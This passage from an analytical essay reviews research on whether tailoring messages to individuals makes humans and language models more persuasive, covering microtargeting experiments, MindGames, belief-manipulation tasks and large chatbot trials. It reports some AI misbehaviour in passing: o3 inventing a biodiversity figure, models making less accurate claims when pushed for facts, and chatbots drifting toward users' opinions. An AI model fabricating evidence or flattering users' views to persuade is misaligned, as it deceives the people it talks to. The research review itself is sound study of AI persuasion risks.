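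The clearest match between party and message was that Democrats responded better to advertisements favouring their own side. These moved favourability among Democrats 0.106 in the intended direction, while advertisements favouring the Republican side moved it 0.026 in the wrong direction. Republicans responded about equally to both. This finding is of little use to a persuader, because a Clinton campaign will only run pro-Clinton advertisements. It needs to know which of them to show to whom, and it can't learn that from a comparison between the two sides.

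Even large experiments have trouble detecting differences between groups that would be useful to a campaign. Suppose facts about a carbon tax beat a story by half a point among Democrats, and the story beats the facts by half a point among Republicans. If the two parties are equally large, tailoring the message by party gains a quarter of a point on average over sending everyone the same message. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment on just these two messages would need about 78,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the parties. That is more than twice as many as Coppock and colleagues had for all 49 advertisements.

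### Do groups change their minds in parallel?

Coppock has since argued more generally, in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, that when people with different politics receive the same information, they change their minds in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they can remain far apart. Coppock defended this thesis before five other political scientists in *Conversation Among Critics* (2023). In one set of 20 experiments, Coppock found no group that moved away from the information it received, whether the groups were based on demographics, earlier attitudes or both.

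The evidence that groups move in the same direction is stronger than the evidence that they move by similar amounts, but tailoring depends on the amounts. Suppose a factual message moves Democrats 6 points and Republicans 2, while a story moves Democrats 2 and Republicans 6. Both parties move in the intended direction, by an average of 4 points across the two messages. Giving each party the message that moves it more would still raise the average effect from 4 points to 6. Parallel updating rules out a benefit from tailoring by group only if each message has nearly the same effect on every group.

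Attempts to use theory to match messages to people have mostly been discouraging. One well-known technique, moral reframing, appeals to values the audience is thought to hold. For example, a message for conservatives might present climate change as a matter of patriotism. Hewitt (2022) reports in *What's at stake in political messaging?* that, in a set of large survey experiments, one message could be many times more effective than another with the same goal, but the group differences predicted by theory were "at best unreliable". The results varied from issue to issue. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that moral reframing does work for climate change, provided communicators avoid incorrect assumptions.

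A failed match doesn't prove that no better match exists. Theorists who assign patriotic messages to conservatives are predicting which message fits whom, and their predictions may be nearly uncorrelated with the truth even if s is large. Campaign staff may predict no better. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when judging how it will affect people unlike them. A better test would use experimental data to choose the matches.

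### Letting data choose the message

For *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues first showed video advertisements to more than 23,000 Americans, according to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Some videos argued about the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and others about universal basic income. Each participant in the treatment groups saw one randomly chosen video, and a control group saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which video would work best for which people.

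In the next phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw a random video, the video that had performed best overall, the video the model chose for them, or no video. Choosing videos based on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall video.

This is the strongest evidence that people differ in which political message moves them. The model's choices did better than the best single video, so the gain cannot have come merely from identifying a strong message. The choices were also tested on people the model had not learned from, which means the gain cannot have come from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A 70% improvement is 0.7 points if the best video moves people by 1 point, and 2.8 points if it moves them by 4.

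But the benefit varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment where the campaign could try to persuade different people on different issues. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the researchers as finding "no evidence" that this approach beat sending everyone "a single, high-quality (pretested) ad".

Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing. Perhaps party, or whichever trait the model used, already captured most of the differences. There may also have been too little data to detect finer ones. Suppose each policy had 20 videos and about 11,500 participants. Each video would then have about 550 people, and splitting them by four yes-or-no traits would leave about 34 per group. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would throw off each group's average by about 4 points. Adding traits lets a model capture more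 differences but makes each estimate noisier, which can cancel the benefit.

David Rand, one of the researchers, says in the MIT News article that a company selling products on Facebook learns whether each customer bought something and can use that to keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely finds out what a voter thought after seeing an advertisement. By this account, campaigns lack data on how voters respond, and describing each voter in more detail wouldn't provide it.

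*Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) provides further evidence that the best message differs between people. It compared two ways of discouraging people from sharing false posts, a nudge to think about accuracy and Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The researchers ranked participants by how much better they expected the nudge to work than the tips. Averaged over different cut-offs, the nudge's advantage was 3.7 percentage points larger among people near the top of the ranking than among all participants (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.7). This shows that the nudge's advantage over the tips varied predictably between people, though it doesn't directly measure the gain from tailoring. The people assigned to the nudge by the rule for choosing between the messages were more digitally literate, on average, than those assigned to the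 tips.

Results from real campaigns look less promising. *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (Tappin, 2024) described a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments on advertisements that American campaigns had paid for. Tappin and colleagues used the group differences found in those experiments to simulate a targeted campaign, and concluded that the benefit would probably be small, "perhaps even negligible given current campaign practices". The two projects are compatible if the differences depend heavily on the issue and the set of messages. A campaign with 20 varied arguments about an unfamiliar bill has more to choose from than one with five similar advertisements about a famous candidate.

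### What group comparisons can miss

Most of these studies compare coarse groups, and Ana may differ from other people of her age and party in ways these comparisons miss. Coppock and colleagues kept their surveys short, so they didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics. They say that even if none of those made a difference, this would not establish that everyone responds alike, because researchers could always discover a trait that nobody had measured.

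Differences in which messages move people could be much larger within demographic groups than between them. In the data from Peng and colleagues, demographics explained only 2.2% of the variance in how people's opinions deviated from the average answer. If demographics explain the same share of the person-by-message differences, and experiments find a standard deviation of 0.5 points between demographic groups, the standard deviation between individuals would be 0.5 / √0.022, or about 3.4 points, and a study of groups would miss nearly all of that variation.

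A persuader would still need to predict those individual differences. In this example, using demographics to choose among five equally strong messages gains 0.58 points. Giving a language model all of a person's earlier answers doubled the explained variance in baseline opinions, to 4.4%. If it also doubled the explained variance in person-by-message differences, the gain would rise to 0.82 points, compared with 3.9 points with perfect knowledge. So even if individuals differ a lot, this kind of model would achieve only about a fifth of the possible gain.

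People disagree about which arguments are persuasive. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 9,702 judgements from people who read excerpts from two debates and said which speaker was more persuasive. The debaters were 13 humans and 9 language models. Groups based on age, gender and political leaning ranked the debaters almost identically. But individuals agreed little about which speaker in a given pair was more persuasive, scoring 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

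Robinson and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that persuasiveness is subjective, not as noise. We would expect low agreement if people had stable and very different tastes, but also if most of them were close to guessing. It is hard to tell which is true without asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. Readers were also judging how persuasive a speaker seemed, which may not match how much the speaker would have changed their opinions.

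The same caution applies to research on matching messages to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports consistent but "rather small" effects across four studies, which measured how persuasive people rated an advertisement. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would move an estimated 2,490 more people per 100,000 above the midpoint of the rating scale, compared with 11,405 for going from the worst possible match to the best. The smaller figure is closer to what a campaign could hope for, because a campaign that ignores personality already sends a mix of good and bad matches.

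Another objection is that tests of ready-made advertisements would tend to understate how much people could differ in their responses to messages written for individuals. Professional advertisers write for large audiences, so they have good reason to drop material that would appeal to a few people and bore or annoy the rest. An argument about how a carbon tax would affect a beekeeper with a diesel van might work very well on that beekeeper, but advertisers would not put it on television.

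Language models make such messages easy to produce, which could increase s. Simply producing more messages has a smaller effect. Going from five equally strong messages to a hundred multiplies the gain by only about 2.2 if the messages are all independent, and by less if they are variations on the same few arguments.

### What experiments can establish about individuals

Experiments can only put bounds on how much individuals vary in which message suits them. Suppose people rate a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100 after reading either the facts or the story. The variance of the advantage of facts over story is

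variance after facts + variance after story − 2 × ρ × (SD after facts) × (SD after story)

where ρ is the correlation between the answer a person would give after the facts and the answer the same person would give after the story. An experiment reveals both standard deviations, but not ρ, because nobody reads only the facts and only the story.

If both standard deviations are 25 points, the standard deviation of the advantage is between 0, when ρ is 1, and 50, when ρ is −1. Values near 50 are absurd, since they would require the strongest supporters after one message to be the strongest opponents after the other. But the plausible values of ρ still allow a wide range, from 3.5 points if ρ is 0.99 to 11 points if ρ is 0.9. Some of that variation would be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, which no persuader could exploit.

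Better baseline predictions help here because they reduce the variation left to explain. In the Twin-2K-500 data, a person's own earlier answer explained about 37% of the variance. Removing that much variance would reduce the standard deviation after each message from 25 points to about 20, and the upper bound on the unexplained part of the advantage from 50 to about 40. The lower bound would stay at zero, so even a user model as good as a person's own earlier answer would do little to settle whether people differ in which message moves them.

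Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. A common one is that a treatment never changes people's order, so that the person with the 300th-highest rating after the facts would also have the 300th-highest after the story. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) explains that, without further assumptions, possible changes in order limit what can be said about who gains and who loses from a treatment. For tailoring, though, assuming a fixed order would rule out the differences the persuader is looking for. When the facts move only Ana and the story moves only Ben, they swap places depending on the message. If both messages produce the same distribution of answers, a fixed order implies that each person would give the same answer after either message.

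Repeated measurement is more promising. Researchers could have 10,000 people each read about 20 issues, ten with facts and ten with a story, assigned at random. They could then calculate how much more facts moved each person than stories did on half of the issues, and test whether that difference predicted the same person's difference on the other half. With 20 points of unexplained variation in each answer and a stable preference equivalent to an s of 2, the correlation between the halves would be only about 0.05. Researchers could learn very little about Ana from a correlation that weak, but with 10,000 people it would be nearly five times its standard error. The design would miss an argument that suits someone on only one issue, and it assumes that reading the earlier messages doesn't change how people respond to the later ones.

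## What persuaders gain from knowing their target

Researchers can measure how much information about a target helps a persuader without first knowing how much people differ. They randomly choose which persuaders see the information, then compare how much each group's targets change their minds. In one artificial game, persuaders almost always failed without the information but often succeeded with it. In most trials with real political opinions, the information has helped little or not at all.

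### A game of selective disclosure

Moore and colleagues built the game MindGames so that a persuader can hardly win without knowing the target. The two players discuss three proposals, A, B and C, on a topic such as AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, such as the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose, say, A. The target starts with five of the facts and prefers C. It would choose B if it knew all nine. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and stays ignorant of two others.

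Suppose the target likes faster development, more safety and more trust. The persuader can get the target to choose A by revealing that A speeds up development and C makes AI less safe. If the persuader also reveals that B raises both speed and trust, the target chooses B. A target with different preferences would need to hear different facts, so neither a standard pitch nor full disclosure works reliably.

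A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that spoil the pitch. The bracket is the chance of having revealed both necessary facts, given that neither spoiling fact has come out. Revealing more facts raises the bracket but lowers the first factor. The chance of success is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

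The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to find out by asking in the "hidden" condition. Moore and colleagues ran both conditions with three kinds of target, using people and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, as persuaders. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
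|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed preferences | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences and the facts it has. o3 was far better than people at persuading this target when it could see the target's preferences and knowledge, but did about as badly as chance when it had to discover them. The human results come from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), in which an earlier model, o1-preview, showed the same pattern.

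In the hidden games, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game compared with 6.1) and gave away more facts (5.3 compared with 2.5). In one game it opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust, and found out several messages later that the target disliked both. Moore and colleagues interpret such behaviour as associative rather than causal reasoning about minds.

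The revealed condition is close to the ideal case for the view that a good enough predictor shows what would change someone's mind. The program follows a simple rule, so anyone who knows its preferences and its five facts can work out what it would choose after any message. A survey profile of a real person may list their values, but it doesn't include the rule that determines how those values and a message would change their opinion.

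### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, people played the target. They were assigned preferences and received a bonus for choosing the proposal that best matched those preferences. o3 gained about 15 percentage points from seeing the target's mind, compared with 59 against the program. With only 43 games in which the target's mind was hidden and 35 in which it was revealed, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −7 to +36 points. Human persuaders gained nothing measurable from seeing the target's mind.

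The hidden condition was easier with people than with the program because people more readily revealed what mattered to them. They asked which option would be best for the environment, or objected that a plan sounded unsafe. In these games, o3 asked only 0.4 questions on average and still won half.

People also responded to arguments that would not have changed the program's choice. The program would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time given the facts that o3 disclosed in its hidden games. Part of the difference comes from ties between proposals, where the program kept its original choice but people could switch to please the persuader without ending up worse off. o3 also won more often against human targets than human persuaders did, though the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions.

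The third experiment used people's own preferences, so it comes closest to testing a user model. Before playing, targets said whether they wanted each thing at stake, such as ocean energy production or the health of marine ecosystems, to increase or decrease. In the revealed condition, the persuader saw the relevant answers. The model won 10 of 23 games without the answers and 17 of 18 with them, a significant difference (p = 0.005). Human persuaders also did better with the answers, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

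These figures leave out most of the games, because Moore and colleagues kept only those in which the target's first choice matched the one implied by their survey answers. This rule removed 125 of the 166 games that o3 completed. It is a reasonable check that targets understood the task, but it also selects people whose survey answers predicted their behaviour, and for whom the user model was therefore accurate.

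Across all the games, seeing the answers multiplied o3's odds of winning by about 1.8, compared with about 22 in the selected games. The approximate 95% interval for the 1.8 figure is 0.8 to 4, so the full data are consistent with no benefit. The full data are also flawed, because some of the added targets may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start and needed no persuading. The experiment suggests that survey answers can be very useful to a persuader when they describe the target correctly, but it doesn't show how much they help with a typical target.

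The proposals were also invented, which gave the persuader more freedom than usual to make up facts about them. One target said they cared most about the health of the oceans, and o3 replied that the turbines in its favoured proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, a figure the game had not supplied. Someone campaigning for a real carbon tax may learn what Ana cares about, but still needs a true, or at least believable, claim that connects the tax to it.

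### Predicting beliefs and producing them

Newer models have done better than o3 at planning what someone else will believe, though on a different task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to give simulated characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. For example, a player might have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player can put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

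For every task, the researchers also wrote a story with the same end state, then asked the models what each character believed. This allows a direct comparison between predicting beliefs and producing them. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To pass the question version, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly.

| | Predicted the beliefs | Produced the beliefs |
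|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

These four models were about equally good at prediction, but their success rates at producing the intended beliefs ranged from 34% to 80%, and the best predictor had the lowest rate. GPT-5's success at producing beliefs hardly depended on its success at prediction. It produced the intended beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those where it had made a mistake.

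The two Claude Haiku models, which are smaller and older, almost never produced a false belief. Most models were much better at predicting beliefs than at producing them, but GPT-5 had no such gap, which suggests that the gap is a limitation of particular systems. It may also reflect difficulty with planning more than with understanding minds. A model can predict what Olivia will believe after each move and still fail to plan a sequence of moves that meets three goals at once.

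Olivia is also far easier to influence than Ana. She goes wherever the player sends her, believes what she sees and has no values or prior opinions. Given Slater and colleagues' result, it is risky to assume that current models would fail the hidden condition of MindGames as o3 did, but the study did not test persuasion by argument.

### Trials of tailored messages

Outside such games, persuaders have incomplete profiles of their targets, who follow no known rule. Four studies have tested whether tailoring helps language models change political opinions under these conditions. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write one message for each of 8,587 participants. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in short debates. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers conversations between 19 models and 76,977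 adults in the UK. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes two experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues with nearly 3,700 Americans.

| Trial | What the model knew | Compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political facts | The same model without the facts | −1.4 points (about −3.6 to 0.8) |
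| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic facts | Human debaters without the facts | 81% higher odds of greater agreement (26% to 161%) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Initial attitude and reasons, in some versions with nine other facts | The same models without the information | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic facts | One generic message from the same model | No gain detected |

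Hackenburg and Margetts found that untailored messages moved opinions by 6.2 points and tailored ones by 4.8. The interval in the table, derived from their p-value of 0.226, includes both a moderate loss and a small gain from tailoring. Their trial is therefore compatible with the much larger study, in which untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points and tailoring added 0.43 points, or about 5%.

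The larger study tested three ways of using the information. The first added the person's initial attitude and written reasons to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations that came with fuller profiles. The third used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies by their predicted persuasiveness. None added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

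The reward models help test the view that persuaders have to learn what moves people from people's reactions. The researchers trained them on records of how opinions had changed in tens of thousands of earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The personalized version also used each person's attitude, reasons and other details, both in training and in conversation. It therefore had the response data that the separate-knowledge view calls for, but knowing the person still added less than 1 point. However, all the drafts followed the same instructions, so they may have been too similar for one to suit Ana much better than another.

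In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, a model argued against people's views on immigration or on what schools should teach. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points whether or not the message was tailored. The researchers mapped the arguments in all the messages and found the same core claims in every condition. Tailoring changed only how the model presented those claims, so someone who would have responded better to a different argument would not have received it.

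### Why the trials seem to disagree

The 81% from Salvi and colleagues doesn't contradict the other three results, because it measures a different comparison. It compares GPT-4 with demographic facts to human debaters without them, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 already had. In the 2024 preprint of the same trial, the advantage of untailored GPT-4 over people was about 21%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.81 by 1.21 suggests that the facts multiplied the odds of greater agreement by about 1.5. If the groups were about equally noisy, the interval for that ratio runs from about 1.0 to 2.2.

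If answers have a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, a standard conversion turns a ratio of 1.5 into 5 or 6 points. The lower end of the interval corresponds to less than 1 point. So even the most favourable of the four trials is consistent with a gain as small as the one found in the largest trial.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misstates the comparison, citing the trial as showing that tailoring raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data. Its own experiment can't test that claim because it tailors the messages in every condition that uses a model.

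Many studies compare language models with human persuaders, but these comparisons reveal little about tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found almost no average difference between models and people, but only one estimate involved tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) showed 400 people advertisements written for particular personality traits, some by a model and some by people. Participants preferred the model's version 51% of the time, which shows that a model can tailor about as well as a copywriter. The experiment included no untailored advertisements, so it can't show that tailoring helped either the model or the copywriters.

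Sample size explains most of the remaining disagreement. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's earlier answers, a trial would need about 19,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. If Argyle and colleagues divided their participants equally among five groups, chance could shift their comparison by about 1.5 points in either direction. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) randomizes whether a model receives a person's list of interests before it designs a programme to change the person's habits. This is the right comparison, but with 300 participants in five conditions, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more.

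Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate stands out from the noise. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. With these signals, the chatbot moved opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). That equals almost 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or about 20 times the gain in the largest trial.

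The signals themselves may not have made the chatbot more persuasive. Whenever the researchers withheld them, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't, so it may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive. Giving the chatbot the same instruction with somebody else's heart rate would show whether the person's own signals mattered.

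The results may be weak because the profiles contained too little information. Even the largest trial, which included people's own explanations of their views, used far less information than a two-hour interview would provide.

More detailed profiles would also have more details to get wrong, and tailoring a message to a wrong profile can be worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic appeals for donations with appeals tailored to the recipient and appeals tailored to somebody else. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to somebody else did worse than generic ones in both, perhaps because readers could tell that the message was meant for another kind of person.

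Suppose correct tailoring adds 1 point to a message's effect and incorrect tailoring subtracts 2. A persuader then has to be right about more than two thirds of recipients to gain anything from tailoring. In most trials, participants fill in their own profiles, so the profiles are largely correct. A company that infers its users' attributes would make more mistakes. Accurate prediction therefore has real but limited value to a persuader, because it helps to avoid incorrectly tailored messages.

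Tailoring can also move a chatbot further towards the user's opinion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a statement on a controversial topic, debate it with a standard chatbot or debate it with one that was given their background. People's opinions barely changed, though they changed somewhat more with the personalized chatbot. The chatbot's position shifted much more, towards the person's, and personalization increased that shift too. If a system trained to please its users has information about Ana's views, it may respond partly by agreeing with them.

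Evidence about how tailored persuasion works is weaker than evidence about whether it works, because researchers often identify a persuader's tactics after the conversation instead of assigning them at random. Jiang and colleagues report that people and chatbots were most likely to change position after the person told a personal story, but people who tell personal stories may already be more open to changing their minds. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, randomized which model people talked to and its general instructions, then used a language model to find persuasive strategies in the transcripts. They did not randomize the strategies themselves, so the strategies' apparent effects may reflect differences between the people who encountered them. The same caution applies to the counts of questions and disclosures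 in MindGames. The largest trial, by contrast, randomly assigned the model one of eight rhetorical strategies, so the differences between those strategies are causal.

### What people say for themselves

A persuader can learn about a target from a stored profile or from what the target says during the conversation. The best-known success of AI persuasion relied on what the targets said. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation.

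The model could respond to the particular evidence each person found convincing. For example, someone might believe that the US government brought down the World Trade Center, and give as evidence that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The useful reply is that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, and this reply doesn't depend on the person's age, party or personality. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

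The comparison group talked with the model about an unrelated subject, so the experiment measured the effect of the whole conversation and can't show how much came from answering each person's own reasons. A generic rebuttal of the most popular arguments for each theory might have had much of the same effect, since many believers in a theory cite the same evidence.

In a follow-up study, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions. Most of the variations made little difference, but the conversations lost their effect when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also from 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well whether or not participants were told this. These results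 suggest that the content of the replies matters more than the identity of the speaker. They don't show whether the replies have to address the individual's reasons or only have to give good evidence against the theory.

Comparisons between conversations and fixed messages don't settle this either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which moved them 6.1 points. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained much more material than the message. Petrova reports that in experiments by Argyle and colleagues, six rounds of debate did no better than a single paragraph with the same core arguments. The results may conflict because conversation helps mainly by delivering more arguments, and responding to the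 person adds little. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiments also differed in their topics, models and participants.

In the largest trial, even the untailored chatbot could learn people's objections from what they said in conversation. The small gain from stored profiles, 0.43 points, therefore measures what a profile added to that, not the value of knowing someone compared with knowing nothing. In MindGames, the gain from access to the target's mind also depended on how much the target said. It was 59 percentage points when the target volunteered nothing, and much less when role-playing targets talked freely.

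A stored profile should therefore help most when the target can't reply, as with an email or an advertisement, or doesn't reveal what matters. But Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no gain from using a profile. Argyle and colleagues also found none in the part of their study that used single messages. Both studies relied mainly on demographics, which rarely reveal a person's reasons.

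A more direct test would collect people's reasons for opposing a carbon tax and have a model write a reply to each person's reasons. Each participant would then be randomly assigned either the reply to their own reasons or the reply to another opponent's, with the two replies matched for length and number of facts. If replies to people's own reasons persuaded them no more than replies to someone else's, personalization would explain little of the debunking conversations' success.

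## What limits persuasion besides knowledge of the person

Stored profiles added only 0.43 points to a chatbot's effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and several other changes to the chatbot added much more. Telling it to argue from facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, added 2.29 points. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The two versions differed only in *post-training*, in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text.

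None of these changes gave the chatbot any information about the person. But they might have helped it make better use of what the person said, so we can't tell from the size of these gains whether understanding the person matters.

### The supply of facts

The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. They used GPT-4o to count the *fact-checkable claims* it made, meaning statements someone could look up, such as the cost of a policy. The table shows results from the last of the study's three experiments, which used the newest models.

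| Instruction to the chatbot | Claims per conversation | Points gained over the basic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any mix of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (basic) | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
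| Ask about the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

The last two instructions relied most on getting to know the person, and they worked worst. One was to find out what the person valued and present the policy in those terms. The other was to ask open questions, reflect the answers back and only then offer evidence. The questions may have been useful but left too little time for arguments, since the chatbot made only two or three claims per conversation. A stored profile should save that time, but profiles made the chatbot little more persuasive.

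Across the experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The kind of claim seems to matter too. Chatbots that cited other people's agreement made 12 claims per conversation but did worse than those with the basic instruction. When told to present facts, Grok-3 made 35 claims and moved people 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them 15.5. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may explain part of their success.

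Asking models for more facts also made their claims less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 78% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate under the other instructions, but only 62% when the model was told to present facts and evidence. For Grok-3, the share fell from 73% to 45%. The models may have run out of relevant facts and started inventing them. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a Llama model told to make up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

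A user model could help a persuader choose facts that are new to the person. If Ana already knows that some carbon taxes return the money to households, telling her will probably do little. But her survey answers reveal only her opinion of the tax. The persuader would also need a record of what she knows about it, and predicting that is different from predicting her opinion.

### Experts against a slowed-down AI

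If AI persuades by supplying facts quickly, it should lose much of its advantage when it has to write at human speed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed UK policies by text with a person or a frontier model, without being told which. The human persuaders included world-championship debaters who had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and practised, and could win £1,000 prizes.

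The AI still won. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They also tested an AI that had to match the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
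| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing the AI down did not reduce what it knew about people, so if it had beaten the debaters mainly by understanding its partners better, it should have kept much of its lead. Speed and length account for about 4 of the 6 points by which it beat uncoached debaters, leaving about 2 for everything else, including any better understanding of its partners. This calculation is rough because the 6-point and 4-point gaps come from separate studies.

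Other results also suggest that understanding the target made little difference. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or attentive listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts. Human persuaders within each group also differed little in persuasiveness, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points. People presumably vary in how well they read others, so persuaders should have differed more if that skill mattered much in these chats.

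But a tie between the AI and the debaters shows only that neither had a clear advantage overall. Both might have relied heavily on understanding their partners. The length limit also gave the AI less room to respond to what people said. Participants rated the slowed-down AI 6.8 points lower on whether they felt understood, but about 11.8 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned.

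Choosing relevant facts may require knowledge of the person. When Ana says that a carbon tax would hurt rural drivers, a good reply contains facts about rural drivers, and the AI can write 300 words of them almost instantly. Counting the claims in that reply doesn't show how much of its effect comes from the number of facts and how much comes from their relevance to her objection.

### Quantity as a substitute for knowing the person

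Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make the case look strong, or a persuader who makes more claims might be more likely to hit on the argument that a particular person finds convincing.

Suppose one claim in ten would matter to Ana, and the persuader doesn't know which. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being one that matters, the chance of making at least one such claim is

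1 − 0.9^n

where n is the number of claims. That comes to 72% for 12 claims and 98% for 37. A persuader who knew exactly what mattered to Ana would need only one claim. Knowing her would therefore raise the chance of success by 28 percentage points for a persuader working at human speed, but by only 2 for the unrestricted AI.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* takes the small gain from stored profiles as support for theories in which people differ little in what moves them. But profiles could also add little when people differ a great deal, if the chatbot makes enough arguments to reach the right one anyway. If so, profiles should be more useful when messages are short. Hackenburg and Margetts's null result with single messages is only weak evidence against this, because their profiles contained little information. A stronger test would give a detailed profile to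 both the slowed-down AI and the unrestricted one, and compare the gains.

### Learning from what changed people's minds

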